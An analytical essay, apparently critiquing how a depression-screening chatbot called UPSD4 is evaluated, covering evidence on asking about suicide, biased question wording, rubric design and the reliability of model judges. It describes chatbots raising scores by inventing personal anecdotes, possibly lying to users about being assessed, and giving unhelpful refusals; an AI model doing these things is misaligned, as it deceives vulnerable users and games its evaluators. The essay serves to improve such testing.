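Health services give advice much closer to GPT-4's approach than to the rubric. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), a guide for mental health practitioners, recommends open and direct language because it builds trust and lets people know they can talk about suicide. It suggests asking, "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" In *Helping patients stay safe from suicide*, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) tells family doctors to ask directly but calmly.

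NHS England also wants practitioners to be warm and to explore suicidal thoughts as part of a wider conversation rather than work through a checklist, and neither organisation recommends bluntness. An older list, *WHO suggestions for GPs who need to assess patients' suicidal ideas*, which the Hong Kong College of Family Physicians published, combines tact with directness. Its six questions begin with feeling unhappy and hopeless, move on to whether life is a burden or not worth living, and end by asking about suicide outright. UPSD4's question about giving up resembles the fourth or fifth. An interviewer who continued to the sixth would get the clearest answer but lose points on the discretion rubric.

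Some people avoid asking directly about suicide because they fear it could put the idea into someone's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which a third of 103 general practitioners in England thought that questions about suicidal behaviour could induce thoughts of self-harm. The paper reviewed 13 others and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them.

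Several of those papers tested telephone counselling or an educational programme, so they reveal little about the effect of the question alone. In a more relevant trial of 2,342 high-school students, the half who answered questions about suicide were less distressed afterwards than the half who did not. In another study, researchers assessed women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts over 764 sessions. Suicidal feelings rose in 16.4% of the sessions and fell in about as many (17.5%).

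Later reviews agree. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress, but they want more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* also found no significant harm across 13 articles. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out harm to a particular participant. That is true, but nobody can rule out harm from not asking either.

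These reviews compare asking with not asking, not direct questions with indirect ones. They remove one reason for asking indirectly, but they don't show that patients disclose more when asked directly. McCabe, Garside and colleagues wrote in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (2016) that there was considerable evidence on what to assess but little on how to ask.

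### Questions that invite a "no"

McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, later supplied some of that evidence. They screened recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient visits in the UK and found 83 occasions on which a psychiatrist asked about suicidal thoughts. Every opening question was a yes-or-no question. Three-quarters had a negative slant, such as "No thoughts of harming yourself?", and the rest had a positive slant, such as "Do you feel life is not worth living?"

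| Slant of the question | Patient said no | Patient said yes | Patient gave a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (62 questions) | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Positive (21 questions) | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

Patients answered yes to positively worded questions about as often as they answered no. McCabe and colleagues take this to mean that positive wording didn't push patients towards yes, whereas negative wording pushed them towards no. When a patient said no, the psychiatrist moved on to another topic.

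The psychiatrists might have used negative wording mainly with patients they thought were safe, which would produce the same pattern. McCabe and colleagues found no significant link between a patient's level of suicidal thinking and how the question was worded, but the sample was too small to rule one out. About nine in ten of the patients had schizophrenia, so the percentages may not apply to people with depression. The general effect is still plausible, because agreeing with a question takes less effort than correcting it.

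UPSD4's example of a loading question, about the bright future, has the same defect. Someone who feels hopeless can end the discussion by saying "I suppose so", but to answer honestly they have to contradict someone who sounds like a friend. NHS England warns practitioners against a very similar question, "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?"

Cao and colleagues say that loading a question encourages people to report things they would otherwise hide. That makes sense if the question assumes the embarrassing answer. "How much did you drink last night?" makes drinking easier to admit than "You didn't drink last night, did you?" But the bright-future question assumes that nothing is wrong. Asking instead what makes the future look so bleak could lead a healthy person to report a symptom they don't have. UPSD4's forgiving question, about what has been on the person's mind, avoids both problems.

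NHS England tells practitioners not to take a denial of suicidal thoughts at face value. UPSD4 cannot change a slot once it is filled, so if a patient answers "I suppose so", it could permanently record that the patient does not feel hopeless. The judge may still give the question a good score for hinting at the subject.

McCabe and colleagues write that "any" biases a question towards no and "some" biases it towards yes. They cite a randomised trial in which doctors were better at bringing out patients' unmet concerns when they asked about "some" other concerns rather than "any". Plain GPT-4 asked the with-stigma patient about "any thoughts" of self-harm, and UPSD4 asked about "any moments" when things felt too much. UPSD4's style got better discretion scores, but its question was also biased towards no.

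### Evidence for gentler questions

In *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a study in two regions of India, a minority of the women considered questions about suicide unacceptable or feared that the questions would cause distress. Others thought it was important to ask. An interviewer who upsets someone with such a question may lose that person's cooperation for the rest of the conversation.

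Clinicians also use techniques similar to UPSD4's. NHS England suggests saying that many people have thoughts about ending their lives, then asking whether the patient has had them. Like UPSD4's nominative technique, this mentions other people first so that the patient feels less unusual, but it refers to suicide explicitly. UPSD4's example mentions people who want everything to stop, which could mean suicide or just exhaustion.

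UPSD4's developers relied on forgiving wording, a popular and reasonable idea that may work but has little experimental support. According to Krumpal, most of the advice in textbooks comes from survey practice, and a recent experiment gave inconsistent results.

There is better evidence that people reveal more when no interviewer is present. Krumpal reports that people often admitted to more depression, anxiety and drug use when they filled in a questionnaire themselves. In one comparison, from a presentation hosted by the National Academies, people were 1.48 times as likely to report ever having used marijuana when they answered a computer as when they answered an interviewer. Researchers usually assume that the higher figure is more accurate, because few people falsely confess to something embarrassing. They can check the answers against medical or administrative records where those exist.

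This could help any chatbot, and it might help a blunt one more. If people open up to computers because nobody is there to judge them, a chatbot that acts like a friend may bring back some of the embarrassment. Cao and colleagues couldn't test this, because their simulated patients played people who believed they were talking to a psychologist.

### One exchange scored twice

A better rubric would score tact separately from clarity, and would also record whether the interviewer got an answer. For questions about suicide, it could look like this:

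| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tact | Judges, startles or pressures the patient | Considerate, but abrupt or based on an invented experience | Considerate and honest, and leaves room to decline |
| Clarity | The patient couldn't tell that the question was about suicide, or the wording pushes towards one answer | The question could be about suicide or something milder | The question is clearly about suicide, and yes and no are equally easy to say |
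| Answer | Unclear or missing, and the chatbot moves on | Unclear or refused, and the chatbot notes this for later | A clear yes or no |

Suppose a patient says she is exhausted and feels like a burden to her sister. The chatbot replies that it had a friend who went through a hard time and sometimes wished everything would just stop, then asks whether she ever has days like that. She answers, "Some days, yeah. Who doesn't?" The chatbot says that makes sense and asks how she has been sleeping.

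On the published rubric, this exchange deserves about a 4 because the chatbot asked indirectly, told an anecdote about a friend and put no pressure on her. On the revised rubric, it scores 1 for tact because the friend doesn't exist, 1 for clarity because wanting everything to stop can mean several things, and 0 for the answer because a reader can't tell from the transcript whether she has thought about suicide.

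Now suppose that the chatbot stays on the subject. It says that many people who feel like a burden have thoughts of ending their lives, and asks whether she has had thoughts like that. She says yes, last week. The scores change in opposite directions:

| | First version | With the follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Published discretion score (1 to 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Tact (0 to 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity (0 to 2) | 1 | 2 |
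| Answer (0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |

The published score falls because level 2 describes an interviewer who is sometimes indirect and occasionally asks directly. The second version is a much better interview, and a real judge might be more generous, but it would have to depart from the rubric to prefer that version.

Testers shouldn't add the three new scores together, because a high score for tact could then offset a failure to find out whether a patient was suicidal. They should also check separately what the chatbot does after a patient clearly says they are suicidal, since NHS England expects practitioners to consider whether the person needs immediate help.

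The same three scales work for less dangerous topics, where the result matters less. A chatbot that is vague about appetite may miss one symptom. For most topics, a tester could reasonably accept a somewhat indirect question as long as the patient's answer gives the needed information.

### Telling users about the assessment

None of UPSD4's published instructions tell it to inform users that it is assessing them for depression. A real user could think they were having a friendly chat and then discover that the chatbot had been rating the severity of their depression.

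Cao and colleagues write that they want to identify possible concerns and encourage people to seek professional help. A service that used UPSD4 could remove much of the problem by explaining these aims before the first message. People who agree to an assessment don't need to approve each question in advance, and the interviewer can still raise difficult subjects gradually.

Without that explanation, indirect questions can draw out what someone has deliberately chosen not to disclose. McCabe and colleagues note that patients who admit to suicidal thoughts may face closer observation, a formal mental health assessment or even the removal of their children. Someone who would refuse to answer a direct question for one of these reasons could reveal the same information to a chatbot that seemed to be making conversation. NHS England requires practitioners to explain the limits of confidentiality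 early, because they may have to share what they learn if a life is in immediate danger. Users who don't know they are being assessed can't consider those limits before they answer.

Krumpal cites a review in which promises of confidentiality slightly improved the response rate and the accuracy of answers to sensitive questions. This is some reassurance for developers who worry that an explanation would make people less open. But in three experiments on ordinary topics, very elaborate promises led more people to refuse. A short, plain notice is therefore probably best, although someone seeking help may react differently from someone answering a survey.

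Simulated patients can test part of this by asking, halfway through the interview, whether the chatbot is trying to find out if they are depressed, or whether they are talking to a real person. A chatbot that lies in reply should fail, whatever its discretion score. Developers would need to show the notice to some real users and not others to learn whether it changes what people disclose.

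## Scoring empathy, coherence and fluency

The judge also scores each conversation from 1 to 5 for empathy (understanding and support), coherence (how topics connect) and fluency (the wording of each message). In paraphrase, Cao and colleagues used these rubrics:

| Score | Empathy | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic acknowledgement without real engagement | Disjointed, with abrupt changes of topic | Understandable, but no more than that |
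| 2 | Some understanding, in generic terms | Some attempt at transitions, but unrelated ones that deal only with symptoms | Clear |
| 3 | Shared experiences that make the patient feel understood | Smooth and logical changes of topic | Fluent, but only about symptoms |
| 4 | Frequent references to common experiences or feelings, with meaningful guidance | Indirect references or related anecdotes that lead into the next topic | Engaging and natural, with related experiences |
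| 5 | Personal anecdotes and deep insight that make the patient feel fully understood | Perfectly timed changes of topic throughout | Perfect, and makes the conversation more therapeutic |

UPSD4 has three strategies for empathy. Connection means expressing support, such as telling the patient that the chatbot is there for them. Guidance means offering a suggestion or a personal view, such as saying that talking can help. Feedback means responding to what the patient has been through, such as saying that it is understandable to feel hopeless.

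Two more strategies are meant to improve coherence. Bridging reuses a word from the patient's last message to change the topic, and comment-then-shift makes a short remark about that message before changing the topic. In the published example, the chatbot says that feeling hopeless is tough and can even affect eating, which moves the conversation from mood to appetite. UPSD4 has no strategy for fluency, but its prompt includes instructions to write short messages in varied, colloquial wording.

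### What the strategies added

With the with-stigma patients, the GPT-4 systems scored as follows:

| System | Empathy | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 3.92 |
| UPSD4 on GPT-4, without strategies | 3.06 | 3.45 | 4.06 |
| UPSD4 on GPT-4 | 3.16 | 3.92 | 4.10 |

UPSD4 outscored plain GPT-4 on empathy, coherence and fluency, but by much less than on discretion, where it led by 1.58 points. The strategies account for 0.47 of the 0.53-point gain in coherence but only 0.10 of the 0.30-point gain in empathy.

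With cooperative (non-stigma) patients, the strategies added more to empathy (0.50 points) than to coherence (0.21), the reverse of the pattern with reluctant patients. Cao and colleagues report that UPSD4 used its empathy strategies less with reluctant patients and changed the topic more, which would explain both differences. But the Qwen2 version doesn't fit this explanation, because its strategies added more to empathy with reluctant patients (0.33) than with cooperative ones (0.16). The paper gives no margins of error, so a gain of 0.10 may be noise.

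### Why fluency hardly separates modern models

With the patients with stigma, the six systems built on GPT-4 or Qwen2 differed only slightly in fluency, scoring from 3.77 to 4.10. CPT scored 1.11 and EmoLLM, the small mental-health model, scored 1.61. Fluency was a useful measure when many chatbots wrote broken sentences. Large models rarely do, so the score can identify a chatbot that writes badly but is little help in deciding which of two good ones is better.

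The fluency scores cluster around 4 rather than 5, probably because the top scores depend on things other than language. A 4 requires the chatbot to share related experiences, and a 5 requires a therapeutic effect. Read literally, the rubric gives at most a 3 to a chatbot that asks about symptoms in flawless prose. Plain GPT-4 averaged 3.92 without instructions to share experiences, so the judge probably applied its own idea of fluency at least some of the time.

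Experts don't agree much about fluency either. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate supportive conversations using four published sets of questions. One set included fluency, on which agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may partly be because most of the messages read well, so there were few differences in fluency for the experts to agree on.

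When average scores are near the maximum, testers can still find rare failures by also looking at the worst results. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) collected replies from nine older models to the same 500 counselling messages, and two raters with psychiatric training scored them. Qwen-2.5 averaged 4.59 out of 5 for safety, but 10% of its replies scored 3 or lower, compared with 0.4% of GPT-4o's. Qwen-2.5 also failed to write a coherent reply to someone who was afraid of losing control and harming others. For fluency, testers should therefore report the share of messages that are garbled, cut off or in the wrong language.

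### One anecdote, four higher scores

Shared experiences or anecdotes count towards high scores for empathy, coherence, fluency and discretion, so a chatbot can raise all four scores with this one habit of style.

Suppose a patient says he has been lying awake until four in the morning, and the chatbot wants to know about his appetite. Here are three ways to ask:

- **Plain question:** "That sounds tiring. Has your appetite changed?"
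- **Anecdote:** "Ugh, I had a month like that after I lost my job. By morning I couldn't even look at breakfast. Sound familiar?"
- **Honest link:** "Being awake until four would wear anyone out. Bad nights put some people off their food. Are you eating more, less or about the same?"

If a whole interview continued in each of these styles, a literal reading of the rubrics would give roughly these scores:

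| | Plain question | Anecdote | Honest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Empathy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coherence | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fluency | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.00** | **3.75** | **2.50** |

The anecdote raises every score, although it is false and makes the patient's answer harder to use, because "yeah, totally" could refer to the sleepless month or the breakfast. The honest link is the best question for diagnosis, but its average score is 1.25 points lower.

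Cao and colleagues average the four scores. With the with-stigma patients, UPSD4 on GPT-4 averages 3.74 and plain GPT-4 averages 3.09. Discretion alone accounts for about 60% of that gap, and some of the rest may come from the same style, so the higher average may not reflect an advantage in four separate qualities.

Even if the definitions didn't overlap, one good impression could raise several scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Cao and colleagues' human raters may have shown it. They preferred UPSD4's fluency to plain GPT-4's in 90% of the pairs involving with-stigma patients, although the model judge scored the two only 0.18 points apart. This isn't conclusive, because comparing pairs can turn a small but consistent difference into a large majority. The instructions also defined fluency as a conversational, non-robotic style, so the raters may again have been choosing the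 friendly voice.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of essay scoring, found a halo effect in model judges too, but no model showed a stronger one than the more affected of two human raters using the same form. A common precaution is to have the judge score one quality at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. This is worth doing, but it can't help when the definitions of different qualities include the same thing. Testers also need to remove the anecdotes from the rubrics. To find out how much the anecdotes matter, they can delete them from some transcripts and see which scores fall.

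### Expressed and felt empathy

A transcript shows only expressed empathy, the wording that conveys understanding or concern. Felt empathy, a person's own response to someone else's distress, may not show in the text. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model that played someone with a problem such as a lost job. The participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. How empathic they considered themselves was unrelated to how well they communicated empathy.

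If even people can express empathy without feeling it, a high score for a chatbot's wording is no evidence that it feels anything. Scoring the wording is still reasonable, because that is what the patient receives. But people feel less heard when they are told that a message came from an AI. Cao and colleagues call the interviewer "the psychologist" at every level of empathy in their rubrics, so the judge scores the messages as if a human professional had written them. The score may therefore overestimate how supported a user would feel by a chatbot.

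Researchers also disagree about what counts as empathic wording. The 2026 experiment gave credit for encouraging people to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding. It deducted points for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation towards oneself. The anecdote about the lost job would probably lose points under this scoring, but Cao and colleagues' rubric would reward it.

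Sharing an experience is a normal way for people to show empathy, but a chatbot can evidently seem empathic without inventing one. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found shared experiences in 68.2% of popular Reddit replies to people seeking support. Writers with a psychology background, hired for another part of the study, included them in 17.2% of their replies. Three language models given the same posts as those writers never did, yet readers rated the models' replies as more empathic than the writers' (about 4.2 on average, against 3.7).

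### Warm replies that don't help

A warm reply can still be bad for the person who receives it. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified 15 kinds of ethical violation by chatbots instructed to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which targets unhelpful thoughts and habits. They studied 137 sessions. Seven trained peer counsellors held 110 of them, acting as their own clients, and three licensed psychologists reviewed the other 27, which were simulations based on public counselling transcripts.

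In one simulation, a client said her father seemed to wish she had never been born and that she was a burden. The chatbot acknowledged her pain and repeated the belief back to her. All three psychologists objected that this reinforced a harmful thought that a therapist would have helped her question. A judge looking only for signs of understanding could easily give the same reply a high score. In another case, the chatbot told a lonely client that it was really sorry but couldn't help. It suggested talking to a professional or someone trusted, but gave no crisis contact.

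The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. Iftikhar and colleagues analysed the counsellors' weekly discussions rather than the transcripts for the 110 peer-counsellor sessions. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.

The practitioners also objected to phrases such as "I understand", because a model has no self to do the understanding. By that standard, UPSD4's published examples of connection and guidance are both deceptive. The standard seems too strict for stock phrases, which people often don't mean literally. The objection is much stronger against an invented job loss, which gives the user a false reason to trust the chatbot.

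Badawi and colleagues tried to separate warmth from practical value. Their raters, who were also co-authors but didn't know which model had written each reply, scored six attributes:

| Cognitive support | Average | Affective support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.80 | Empathy | 4.03 |
| Informativeness | 4.11 | Helpfulness | 4.06 |
| Safety | 4.89 | Interpretation | 4.85 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that the models were more reliable at cognitive than affective support. Their scores don't show this, since the cognitive attributes average 4.27 and the affective ones 4.31. Guidance, a cognitive attribute, has the lowest score.

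DeepSeek-Qwen, a small open model, ranked second of nine models for empathy but eighth for guidance. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked sixth for empathy and second for guidance. The raters named a favourite reply for 260 of the 500 messages, choosing Gemini's 84 times and DeepSeek-Qwen's at most 22 times. A chatbot's empathy score is therefore a poor guide to whether its replies are useful or whether experts prefer them.

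UPSD4 is meant to interview users, not treat them, so useful support mostly means assessing them correctly, responding properly to danger and telling them where to find help. The judge gives four scores, but does not score any of these separately.

### Scoring each message or the whole conversation

Cao and colleagues' judge gives one score per quality for the whole conversation, even for fluency, which they define as a property of each response. Scoring every message separately often gives similar results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored 810 simulated conversations for mental-health risks both ways. The average score per turn correlated strongly with the score for the whole conversation (r = 0.87).

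Scoring each turn also shows when something goes wrong. A single score at the end can't distinguish a chatbot that gets steadily worse from one that makes an early mistake and recovers. In the same study, concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some of this increase is probably due to the study's design, since the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

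Averages over turns can hide a serious mistake. If a chatbot scores 4 on 19 messages and 1 on a message that tells a suicidal patient to cheer up, its average is still 3.85. Testers should also report the lowest score.

Other faults are invisible in any single message. One is repetition. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, labelled ten kinds of supportive move, such as validating a feeling or giving advice, and measured how often a move in one message appeared again in the next. They call this stickiness:

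stickiness of move T = P(T in this message | T in the previous message)

Stickiness is how often a speaker who makes a move, such as validating a feeling, repeats it in their next message. If ten of a chatbot's messages validate a feeling and the next message does so again in five cases, the stickiness of validation is 0.5. The average over all moves was 0.50 to 0.56 for three older language models and 0.27 for human supporters. Their scores on a common measure of similarity in meaning were almost the same (0.86 against 0.87), because a chatbot can make the same move in new words.

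The human and model conversations came from different sources, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A chatbot that gives advice in most of its messages will often repeat advice by chance. But the repetition seems to matter to users, who were somewhat less willing to talk to the more repetitive chatbots again. Participants in *MATE* (2025), a study of empathy in conversations with GPT-4o, noticed the repetition only after several turns, when they kept getting the same validation whatever they shared.

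Contradictions and forgotten disclosures are also easy to miss. Suppose a patient says at turn 3 that her mother died in the spring, and at turn 12 the chatbot warmly asks whether her mother has been supportive. A judge that sees only the chatbot's question may give it full marks. In a study by Iftikhar and colleagues, practitioners saw chatbots forget thoughts that users had disclosed early in a session.

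The best approach is to show the judge the conversation up to each message, as Zhan and colleagues did for empathy, and then have it read the whole transcript for repetition and contradictions. This takes more work than giving a single score, but it is practical for an interview as short as 20 turns.

### What to count instead

Observable behaviour is easier to score consistently than a general impression. In the 2025 comparison of rating methods, experts agreed fairly well on whether a supporter encouraged someone to say more or gave unsolicited advice (0.69 for both). They agreed less on whether the supporter had shown understanding (0.43). For an interviewing chatbot, testers could count the following:

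| Quality | Good signs | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | The chatbot responds to the particular problem the patient described | It dismisses a feeling, agrees with a harmful belief or gives unwanted advice |
| Coherence | A new topic follows from something the patient said | It repeats an answered question, contradicts itself or forgets a disclosure |
| Fluency | The patient can understand the message on first reading | The message is garbled, cut off, in the wrong language or full of separate questions |

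Some repetition is necessary. An interviewer has to keep asking questions, so testers should leave questioning out of the stickiness measure. Returning to a topic after an unclear answer is also good practice and shouldn't count as a fault.

Just counting supportive moves would create another ceiling effect. Gueorguieva and colleagues found paraphrasing in 95% to 100% of the models' replies, so its presence can't distinguish the models. The judge has to check whether the paraphrase is accurate and specific. One way to test specificity is to move the chatbot's sympathetic sentence into a conversation with a different patient. If it fits there just as well, it was probably generic.

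Simulated patients make it easy to test whether a chatbot keeps track of what a patient has disclosed, because the tester can script the disclosure. For example, the patient mentions her mother's death at turn 3, and at turn 12 she says that evenings at home are the hardest. The tester then checks whether the chatbot connects the two, ignores the death or asks a question that assumes her mother is alive.

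## Checking the judge

In the UPSD4 test, GPT-4 applied the rubric. Even with clear definitions, a model judge can score too generously, favour a particular style or misread a conversation.

### What a judge's prompt contains

The tester gives the judge, a language model, the rubric and the finished conversation and asks for a score. Cao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. This makes scores easier to reproduce, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time. They also acknowledge that their results may depend on how they worded their prompts, and that repeated runs are expensive.

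Yang and colleagues, who built MentalHospital's patients from health records, wrote a stricter prompt for their judge. The judge starts at level 5 and moves down until the conversation clearly meets a level. At each level, it must quote the evidence and list what is missing, and when in doubt it must choose the lower score. It may not give credit for length, fluency or technical vocabulary unless the rubric asks for them. The quotations let a person check whether the chatbot wrote what the judge credits it with.

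A stricter prompt doesn't necessarily make a judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether model judges could tell when an answer to a patient's medical question left out something important. With one rubric, Llama 3.3 flagged 27% of the incomplete answers. After the researchers added worked examples and an instruction to look for omissions, it flagged 68%. But the probability that it scored a complete answer above an incomplete one hardly changed (0.65 before, 0.64 after, where 0.5 is chance), which suggests that it had mostly become stricter overall.

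### GPT-4 in five roles

In the main version of UPSD4, GPT-4 conducts the interview, plays the patient, records the symptoms, assigns the severity class and judges the conversation. This can hide errors, because the process involves no other model or person that might interpret the conversation differently.

For example, GPT-4 wrote both UPSD4's ambiguous hint about giving up and the patient's answer, decided whether the answer settled the question of suicide, and scored the hint for tact. If GPT-4 reads the hint the same way in every role, nobody will notice that it was unclear.

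| Role | Error that the other roles could hide | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Its hints are clear to GPT-4 but not to people | Ask people what they think each question means |
| Patient | It answers hints more readily than a person would | Use a different model as the patient |
| Symptom tracker | It treats a vague answer as a definite one | Have clinicians fill in the slots from the transcript |
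| Diagnostician | It has the same stereotype of "mild" or "severe" as the patient model | Have a different model or a clinician assign the severity |
| Judge | It rewards wording that it would have chosen itself | Have a different model score the same transcripts |

The version of UPSD4 built on Qwen2 partly checks whether GPT-4, as judge, is biased towards its own prose, because a different model conducts the interview. For the with-stigma patients, this version scored 1.25 points higher for discretion than plain Qwen2. The corresponding gain on GPT-4 was 1.58, so bias towards GPT-4's own prose can't explain most of the improvement. GPT-4 also didn't consistently score its own plain interviews higher than Qwen2's. For non-stigma patients, plain Qwen2 averaged 2.73 over the four qualities and plain GPT-4 averaged 2.69. For with-stigma patients, GPT-4 was ahead by 3.09 to 2.81.

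Self-preference matters less when both chatbots run on the same model, as in the comparison of UPSD4 with plain GPT-4. It matters more for the claim that UPSD4 works better on GPT-4 than on Qwen2 (3.74 against 3.40 for the with-stigma patients), because GPT-4 was judging its own writing against Qwen2's.

Testers can easily try a new judge, symptom tracker or diagnostician by running it on saved transcripts, but a new patient or interviewer requires new conversations. It is best to change one role at a time, because otherwise a different result could have several causes.

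### Testing for self-preference

*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check. Six models wrote conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. One of the six, GPT-5-nano, also judged the conversations, and GLM-5 then scored them again.

GPT-5-nano gave its own conversations an average of 4.45 out of 5, and GLM-5 gave them 4.69. Meng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-nano did not inflate its own scores, but GLM-5 might give every model higher scores. A fairer test is to compare how far each judge put GPT-5-nano ahead of the other five models. Its lead was 0.81 points by its own scoring and 0.92 by GLM-5's, so there is still no sign of favouritism overall. The choice of judge did affect first place, as GPT-5-nano ranked itself first and GLM-5 ranked Phi-4 first.

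### Length and order

DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that found model judges were biased by an answer's length and its position in a comparison. They also cite later work on a different benchmark that found no length bias. Testing the judge being used is therefore safer than assuming either result.

Evaluators can test whether the judge favors longer text by adding a few harmless sentences to some of the chatbot's messages and seeing whether the scores rise. Length matters in UPSD4 because an interview ends early if the diagnosis is complete but can last all 20 turns if the patient keeps refusing. Chatbots that learn less may therefore produce longer transcripts.

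When a judge compares two conversations, the order in which they are shown can affect the result. UPSD4's model judge avoided this problem by scoring each conversation separately. A tester who compares pairs should present each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same conversation wins both times.

### Ten scores that are all one point too high

Suppose experts and a model judge score the same ten conversations for empathy:

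| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The judge ranks the conversations in the same order as the experts, so its correlation with them is 1, but it never gives the same score as they do. If a chatbot needed a 4 to pass, the experts would pass two conversations and the judge would pass five.

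Three other statistics show the problem more clearly. **Mean absolute error** is the average size of the difference between two sets of scores, regardless of direction. Here it is 1 point.

**Kappa** measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of exact matches, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₒ is 0 and pₑ is 0.21, so kappa is −0.27. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.

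Ordinary kappa treats a one-point error as no better than a four-point error. **Quadratic weighted kappa** penalises each error by its square, so a four-point error counts 16 times as much as a one-point error:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the paired scores. Dₑ is the average squared difference when every expert score is paired with every judge score. In the example, Dₒ is 1 and Dₑ is 3.1, so weighted kappa is 0.68. Many researchers would call that substantial agreement, although none of the judge's scores matched the expert's.

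This judge is easy to correct by subtracting one point from each score. A correlation alone, such as PSYCHE's 0.85 with a psychiatrist, doesn't show whether a judge needs such a correction. Weighted kappa falls when a judge scores too high, but it also falls when the judge ranks conversations in the wrong order, so testers should report the average difference in scores as well.

### MentalHospital's judges

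Yang and colleagues found a judge much like the invented one. Their general-purpose model judge had a weighted kappa of 0.677 with experts but gave the exact score only 22.5% of the time, with a mean absolute error of 0.875. An untrained Qwen3-8B has identical figures on the empathy scale. It is a small model, so a stronger one might have done better. The figures are also consistent with a test of 40 items, with nine exact scores and 31 errors totalling 35 points. If so, at least 27 of the errors were by a single point.

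Yang and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model for each of five scales. They first used judgements that several large models agreed on. Where those models disagreed, clinicians chose the best judgement. On empathy, weighted kappa rose to 0.926 and exact agreement to 72.5%. The average weighted kappa across the five scales rose from 0.759 to 0.944. Readers of the abstract and introduction might overestimate the gain by comparing 0.677, which is for one scale, with 0.944, which is the average of all five.

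The test was also easier than normal use because Yang and colleagues kept only items on which all three expert scorers agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases. The items also came from models, so the judge's agreement with experts may not carry over to human interviewers. The trained judge gave the psychiatrists and psychology experts who interviewed MentalHospital's patients an average of 1.22 out of 5 for empathy. These interviewers may have been brisk, but experts would need to score their interviews too before anyone could conclude that.

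### Some qualities are harder to judge than others

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four model judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. They all rated replies to the same 1,000 counselling messages in English. The judges inflated some qualities much more than others:

| Quality | Experts' average | Difference for the four judges |
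|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.0 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 3.9 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Guidance | 3.7 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 4.0 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Safety | 4.7 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The small difference for safety isn't very reassuring, because the experts' average was already 4.7 and a judge could add at most about 0.3 points. The judges were also poor at ranking the safety of the nine models that wrote the replies, with consistency between 0.26 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

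For empathy, the judges ranked the models well (0.84 to 0.91) but agreed poorly with the experts when the measure also took into account how high the scores were (0.29 to 0.50). Even the rankings are uncertain because there were only nine models. Each model's score was also an average over all 1,000 messages, and single scores were much less accurate. The published squared errors imply that a judge's empathy score for one reply would typically be off by almost 0.9 points, even after subtracting the judge's average inflation.

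The most favourable evidence comes from the 2025 comparison of rating methods by Kumar and colleagues. Across 21 questions about supportive conversations, the median weighted kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts and 0.58 between pairs of experts. This is a good result, because we can't reasonably expect a judge to agree with experts much more than they agree with each other. The comparison slightly favours the model, though, because Kumar and colleagues compared its scores with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score.

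The model did worst at noticing when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. Its weighted kappa was 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between experts. This is one of the more important faults to catch in a mental-health chatbot, and the good overall median hides how poorly the model detects it.

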